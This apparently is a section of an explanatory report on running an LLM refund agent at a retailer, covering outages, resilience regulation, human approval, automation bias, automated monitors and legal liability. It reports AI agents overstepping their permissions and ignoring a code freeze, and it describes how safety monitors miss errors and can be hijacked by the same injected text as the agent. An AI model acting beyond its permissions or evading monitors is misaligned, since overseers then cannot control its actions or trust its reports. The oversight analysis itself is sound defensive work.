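| Failure | Older model, same provider | Same model through another cloud | Second provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government suspends one model | Works | Fails | Works, unless the order covers its model too |
| Provider ends the contract | Probably fails | Depends on the terms | Works |
| Provider's own servers fail | Probably fails | Often works | Works |
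| A shared cloud or network company fails | Probably fails | Works if the route avoids that company | Works only if it doesn't use the same company |

Fable 5 was unavailable from Anthropic and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so buying the same model from several sellers would not have helped. Switching to the older model, which is the cheapest fallback, would have helped. In the Cloudflare outage, a company with contracts with both OpenAI and Anthropic might have lost access to both. A company that rents two providers' models through one cloud company could likewise lose both if that cloud fails.

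The second model won't work as well with the instructions, tool descriptions and tests written for the first. It may call tools in a different format, need clearer wording about dented boxes, or reject a setting that the first accepts. It also needs its own 30,000 or so clean test runs, however well the first model did.

Greenberg Traurig lists further things a company should check before it reroutes work, including its promises to customers, restrictions on where data may go, and validation procedures. All this is much easier to do before an emergency. The retailer could send 5% of its requests to the second provider all year. At 250 requests a day, it would reach 30,000 in four months. It would also find out quickly if a login or tool had stopped working.

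Capacity may be a problem too. When a large provider fails, many of its customers will switch to the others at once, and providers commonly limit how much each account can use. An account that normally handles 250 requests a day may not be able to handle 5,000, so the retailer should agree on the higher limit with the provider in advance.

A retailer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't depend on a model provider, but it needs staff and hardware, and the model may be easier to hijack. This is probably excessive for refunds, because most outages last hours and a queue with an automatic reply is enough. Paying for a second provider is worthwhile when a model might be unavailable for weeks.

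### Going back to forms and clerks

At three minutes each, 5,000 requests a day would take clerks 250 hours, or about 31 people working eight-hour shifts. If the retailer has kept only three clerks for difficult cases, they can handle 480 a day. Some of the first day's customers would then wait ten days, and the queue would keep growing.

The retailer can reduce the work by using a web form backed by a conventional refund program. If 70% of customers can use the form, the other 1,500 requests need nine or ten clerks. The program will pay some false claims that a clerk might have questioned, so the retailer could lower the cap to £50 until the agent is back.

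The retailer must still have clerks who can take over. Staff who see only the agent's difficult cases may have forgotten the ordinary procedure, and newer ones may never have learned it. Their accounts may no longer have permission to issue refunds. Giving each clerk some ordinary requests every month would keep them in practice and reveal such problems, but the retailer would be paying for work the agent could do more cheaply.

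The return to normal also needs planning. If nobody handled any refunds for 18 days, 90,000 requests would be waiting, and about 72,000 of those customers would be due a total of £3.24 million. If refunds were limited to £250,000 a day and new requests used £180,000 of that, clearing the backlog would take 46 days. To clear it sooner, somebody would have to decide to raise the limit, perhaps just when the model had come back with untested changes.

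### What the EU and UK rules require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and many other financial firms to plan for these failures since January 2025. They must keep a register of contracts with technology suppliers, report major incidents, test their systems and consider whether a new contract would make them too dependent on one supplier. If a supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit strategy. When a firm restores backups on its own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the source system. DORA has no special rules for agents, but a rented LLM very likely counts as a technology service.

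DORA also lets European supervisors oversee suppliers that they designate as critical. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell access to LLMs, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

The UK's rules use the same method as the retailer above. Banks, insurers and certain other firms must identify their important business services, set an "impact tolerance" for each, and test whether they can stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. They had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could. A separate regime, in force since January 2025, allows the Treasury to designate critical third parties, which must then test their resilience and report incidents to regulators. A year later the Treasury had designated nobody, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate critical AI and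 cloud providers by the end of 2026.

In its response to the Financial Stability Board, JPMorgan Chase asked policymakers to expect suppliers to maintain minimum controls and share information with customers. The request suits the bank, since suppliers would carry more of the burden, but it is also reasonable. A customer can rehearse losing a model and still have no way to test whether the provider could restore it.

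If the retailer only sells goods, it is outside both regimes and has to rely mainly on its contract for notice. Even a generous contract would not have given Anthropic's customers a day's warning of the government's order in June.

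## Does human approval keep people in control, and who answers for an agent's mistakes?

Human approval is a safeguard when the approver has time to read each case, sees the original facts and can say no. When approvers face hundreds of requests, they tend to agree with the software, and their approval gives the company little protection. Either way, the company usually has to answer for the agent's mistakes.

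### Approving, sampling and interrupting

The retailer could have a clerk approve every refund before the agent pays it, or only selected refunds. It could also let the agent act alone while a clerk watches, ready to interrupt.

In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board calls the first arrangement "human-in-the-loop" and suggests it for decisions such as health insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed. It uses "human-on-the-loop" for arrangements where people step in periodically or only when necessary, for example when a customer using a chatbot becomes frustrated.

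For payments, it matters a great deal whether a person must approve the action beforehand or can only interrupt it afterwards. A clerk who must approve a £90 refund can stop it, but one who is only watching has about two seconds between the agent's payment call and the bank's confirmation, so she can end a series of wrong payments but not prevent the first. Interrupting works much better if the retailer holds each payment for half an hour.

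The draft also lists "contestability", which means that customers can appeal. This check takes little effort, and the customer, unlike the clerk, knows whether the lid was cracked. But only customers who have lost out will appeal.

### Which 5% should people read?

At three minutes each, reviewing all 5,000 daily requests would take 250 hours, the same as handling them without the agent. Reviewing 5% of them, or 250 requests, takes 12.5 hours, which two clerks can do in a day. If the retailer gave all 5,000 to one clerk on an eight-hour shift, she would have less than six seconds for each.

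The benefit of reviewing 5% depends on which requests the clerks read. The number of wrong decisions they stop is

$$\text{stopped} = E \times r \times d$$

where $E$ is the number of wrong decisions a day, $r$ is the share of them that reach a reviewer, and $d$ is the share of those that the reviewer notices. Suppose the agent gets 50 requests a day wrong and reviewers notice 70% of the errors in front of them.

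| Requests reviewed | Hours a day | Errors among them | Errors stopped | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 5% | 12.5 | 2.5 | about 2 | about 48 |
| 5% chosen by a rule that finds 60% of errors | 12.5 | 30 | 21 | 29 |
| All | 250 | 50 | 35 | 15 |

A good rule for choosing which decisions people review stops about twelve times as many errors as a random sample for the same wages. The rule has to rely on signs of trouble, because nobody knows yet which decisions are wrong. For the refund agent, these signs might be a courier's record that contradicts the customer, an order with two delivery addresses, or a request that the agent refused yesterday. Princeton's tests showed that an agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is wrong.

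A rule based only on the amount of money involved would miss a lot. If nobody checks claims under £50, fraudsters soon learn to ask for £49. A rule that selects only payments will miss every customer whom the agent wrongly refused. The rule should also cover actions that involve little money but are hard to reverse, such as sending an email that contains somebody else's address.

The retailer should still choose perhaps 50 of the 250 at random. These random checks will stop few errors, but they are the only way to find out which errors the rule misses. Over 30 days they add up to 1,500 requests, enough to notice if the agent has begun to fail on a kind of order that nobody had thought to flag.

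Ordinary code should enforce approval rules. Sheppard Mullin reports FINRA's warning that agents may act without meaningful human validation if firms don't clearly define and enforce approval mechanisms. Jason Lemkin's code freeze is an example of a rule that was not enforced.

### How many errors do reviewers notice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion more than the evidence warrants. People may follow a wrong suggestion, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

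Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested the second kind of error with students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that usually pointed out important events. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time. Students without the aid responded correctly to the same events 97% of the time.

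Experts also follow wrong suggestions from AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82% and 46%, but they still got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

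Reviewing refunds is also difficult because most of them are fine. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If reviewing refunds is at all similar, a good selection rule puts more errors in front of the clerks and also makes them more likely to stay alert, because 12% of the requests they see are wrong instead of 1%.

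None of these experiments involved refunds or language models, so the percentages probably don't apply here. But the direction of the effect is consistent enough that the retailer shouldn't assume its clerks are unaffected.

Evidence from agents themselves mostly concerns what people click. Anthropic (2026), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, studied users of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for some 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.)

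Anthropic interprets the figures as people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one, so she has less reason to interrupt. The extra interruptions by people who no longer approve each step may only partly replace those refusals. The figures don't measure whether either group caught more mistakes.

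According to another Anthropic post from 2026, about Claude Code's "auto mode", users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. This may mean that users approved requests without checking them, but the rate would also be appropriate if 93% of the requests were harmless.

The retailer can test its clerks as it would an LLM grader, by planting errors. Airports do this when they project pictures of weapons into images of real luggage. If the retailer slips five wrong refunds a day into the clerks' pile, it will have planted 100 after 20 working days. If the clerks have stopped 70 of them, the true rate at which they catch planted errors is probably between about 60% and 80%. The software must cancel any planted refund that a clerk approves.

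The clerk's check depends as much on what she sees as on how carefully she looks. If her screen shows only "Damaged kettle, £45. Approve?", she has just the agent's version of the facts and will approve its mistakes. She also needs the customer's message and the order record beside it. She still can't see the lid, so she has to be able to ask for a photograph when a claim is doubtful.

A clerk whose bonus depends on clearing 160 requests a shift also has an incentive to approve them without careful review. The Financial Stability Board describes effective oversight as requiring the "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and recommends measuring the quality of people's oversight decisions. The draft also suggests investigating reviewers who always agree with the agent, and those who override it so often that something else must be wrong.

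### From "synthetic employees" to approval triggers

The board's final guidance of 15 October relies on human approval for selected actions. CNA reports that under the guidance, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and that closer oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. The guidance is voluntary, and DIGIT notes that smaller organisations and lower-risk applications may need less oversight.

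The June draft suggests possible triggers for human approval, such as a transaction above a certain value, which one or two people would approve, or any step outside the scope that people originally gave the agent. It also mentions keeping agents away from payment systems altogether, so that a person makes each payment. A bank might do that for large transfers, but the retailer would have to pay thousands of refunds by hand.

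The final guidance also dropped the draft's advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt human resources controls to them. It now states that agents don't reason like humans, which may explain the change. Controls on staff rely on people understanding a warning, remembering it and wanting to keep their job, and a company can't assume the same of an agent.

Human approval seems to work in one of the draft's case studies. A large international bank monitors over 80 million signals a day from payments and digital banking. Its agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules for detecting them, and the bank's fraud analysts must approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses in the first half of the 2026 financial year were more than 20% lower than a year earlier.

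The analysts have several advantages that a clerk approving 200 transactions a day lacks. They approve rules instead of individual transactions, so one careful decision can cover millions of payments. They are also specialists, can take time to consider a proposed rule, and can withdraw one that turns out badly.

The fall in losses is weaker evidence than it seems, because fraud varies from year to year and the bank may have changed other things. The case study also doesn't give the number of proposals the analysts rejected. If they rejected almost none, either the agent is very good or the analysts have stopped checking its proposals.

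The retailer could copy the idea. An agent might notice that one courier's parcels often arrive broken and propose a rule that customers who receive them needn't send photographs. The head of customer service would see what the rule would have cost last month, then approve or reject it once. If approved, ordinary code would apply it to everyone.

### Can software watch the agents?

Many in the industry think that people can't keep up by reading what agents do, and the Financial Stability Board's draft largely accepts this. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports the board's view that real-time human monitoring becomes more impractical as agents spread, and that another agent may sometimes have to help monitor the steps. JPMorgan Chase told the board that it wants "scalable" governance. Its list of practices includes "escalation boundaries"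 for higher-risk actions, circuit breakers and a way for people to override the agent, which involves people at a few chosen points.

The best argument for automated monitoring is that human review is worse than people imagine. A monitor can read every step of all 5,000 runs within seconds, and its accuracy doesn't drop late in the day. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model trained to criticise code caught more deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did.

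Claude Code's auto mode is such a monitor in commercial use. A second model decides whether the agent's riskier actions may go ahead without the user's approval. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. But if a monitor at the refund desk did equally well, it would stop about 41 of the 50 daily errors and raise 20 false alarms, which a clerk could check in an hour. On the earlier assumption, people reading all 5,000 requests would stop 35 of the errors and need 250 hours.

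The figure of 41 errors assumes that the monitor recognises a wrong refund as easily as it recognises a coding agent's overreach, but the monitor may misunderstand the same messages as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many models' answers to test questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

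Suppose the retailer adds a second monitor that also misses 17% of errors. If the two monitors' mistakes were independent, only one or two of the 50 errors a day would get past both. If they always missed the same errors, eight or nine would still get through. The retailer can't tell from each monitor's score alone how much their mistakes overlap, so it has to plant errors and count how many get past both.

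An attacker can exploit the overlap, because text that hijacks the agent may also hijack a monitor that reads it. Anthropic therefore gives its monitor the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not tool results or the agent's explanations. This makes sense when the user is a programmer working on his own code, but at the refund desk the user may be the attacker. The retailer could also withhold the customer's message from the monitor, but then the monitor couldn't check whether the message describes a damaged kettle.

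Those who want to keep human approval also point out that some acts can't be undone. A company can tolerate letting through 17% of wrong £45 refunds, but not 17% of attempts to delete its customer database. Irreversible acts may be rare enough for people to review. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface appeared irreversible, and that 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Claude classified the actions, so both figures are rough. If the refund agent sent 0.8% of its requests for approval, a clerk would have 40 to read, which would take two hours.

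A refund desk would have a larger share of irreversible actions, because every email it sends is irreversible. But most of those emails are harmless, and code can check the address and the amount. Human approval seems worthwhile for actions that are irreversible, serious and rare. For routine refunds, the evidence supports hard limits in code, a monitor that chooses most of the cases people read, and a random sample to check the monitor.

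### Who pays for a wrong answer?

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with Air Canada's policy, which didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page over another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars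 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. Other courts still seem likely to follow its reasoning, because companies already answer for what their staff and websites tell customers. If the refund agent emails a customer that she has 60 days to return a kettle, the retailer should expect to honour that. California has ruled out part of Air Canada's argument by statute. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

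In later US cases, courts have considered whether the software's supplier is also liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, because the employers had allegedly delegated part of the hiring decision to its software. The judge did not find that Workday had discriminated, but the ruling means a supplier can't assume its customers will bear all the liability.

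*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an agent in the newer sense, Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on a user's behalf. In March 2026 another federal judge in California temporarily barred Comet from customers' Amazon accounts, reasoning that permission from the customers probably didn't amount to permission from Amazon. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. The retailer may find itself in Amazon's position when customers send their own agents to ask for refunds.

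The retailer is responsible to the customer, but it can still try to recover the money from its model provider. Its chances depend on the contract, and software suppliers commonly limit what they will pay.

### Which person answers?

Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a financial firm has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager as well as the firm, but they have to show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

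In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system that failed badly and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not made sure that TSB got adequate assurance that its main supplier was ready. The case involved conventional software, but a manager whose bank rents an LLM is in a similar position, since much of what could go wrong is inside another company.

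The Financial Conduct Authority has said it doesn't plan special rules for AI. It relies on the senior managers regime and its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the UK's "wait-and-see" approach and asked the authority to explain, by the end of the year, how much managers need to understand about the AI they are responsible for. The examples of good and poor practice the authority published in October should help managers judge what counts as reasonable. But "reasonable steps" is a flexible standard, and nobody will know exactly what it requires for agents until a regulator brings a case.

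The EU's AI Act focuses on the people who supervise AI systems. Article 14 requires a high-risk system to be designed so that its supervisors can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Like the Act's logging rules, these duties don't apply yet and probably won't cover the refund agent, but they would make a sensible job description for the retailer's two clerks.

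Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, asks organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and tell users what they are responsible for. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions, and regular checks on whether that approval is still effective. These recommendations are close to the Financial Stability Board's final position, and the framework applies to shops as well as banks.

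### Answerable but unable to intervene

These rules make it fairly easy to name somebody who is responsible, but they don't ensure that the person could have prevented the mistake. According to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), the board's draft warned that agents might stray from a firm's intentions without staff being aware or able to intervene quickly. The draft still holds firms and individuals ultimately accountable, even when machines do most of the monitoring.

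Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls the person caught in this gap a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system they only partly control. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. The human driver had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, although it had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had given one person the tedious job of watching a car that usually drove itself.

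The driver was at fault, but a company that relies on people's concentration, knowing that it lapses, has also made a choice. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse, because it makes a faulty system look safe and shifts responsibility to frontline staff. He wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

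At the retailer, the clerk with six seconds per refund is the most exposed to blame, because her name is on every approval even though she has no real chance to refuse any. The head of customer service, who signed the refund policy, can't stop an individual payment either. But she can decide beforehand how much the agent may pay, how many requests each clerk reads and who may switch the agent off at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Abarca was similarly fined for not obtaining assurance before the move, when there was still time to postpone it.
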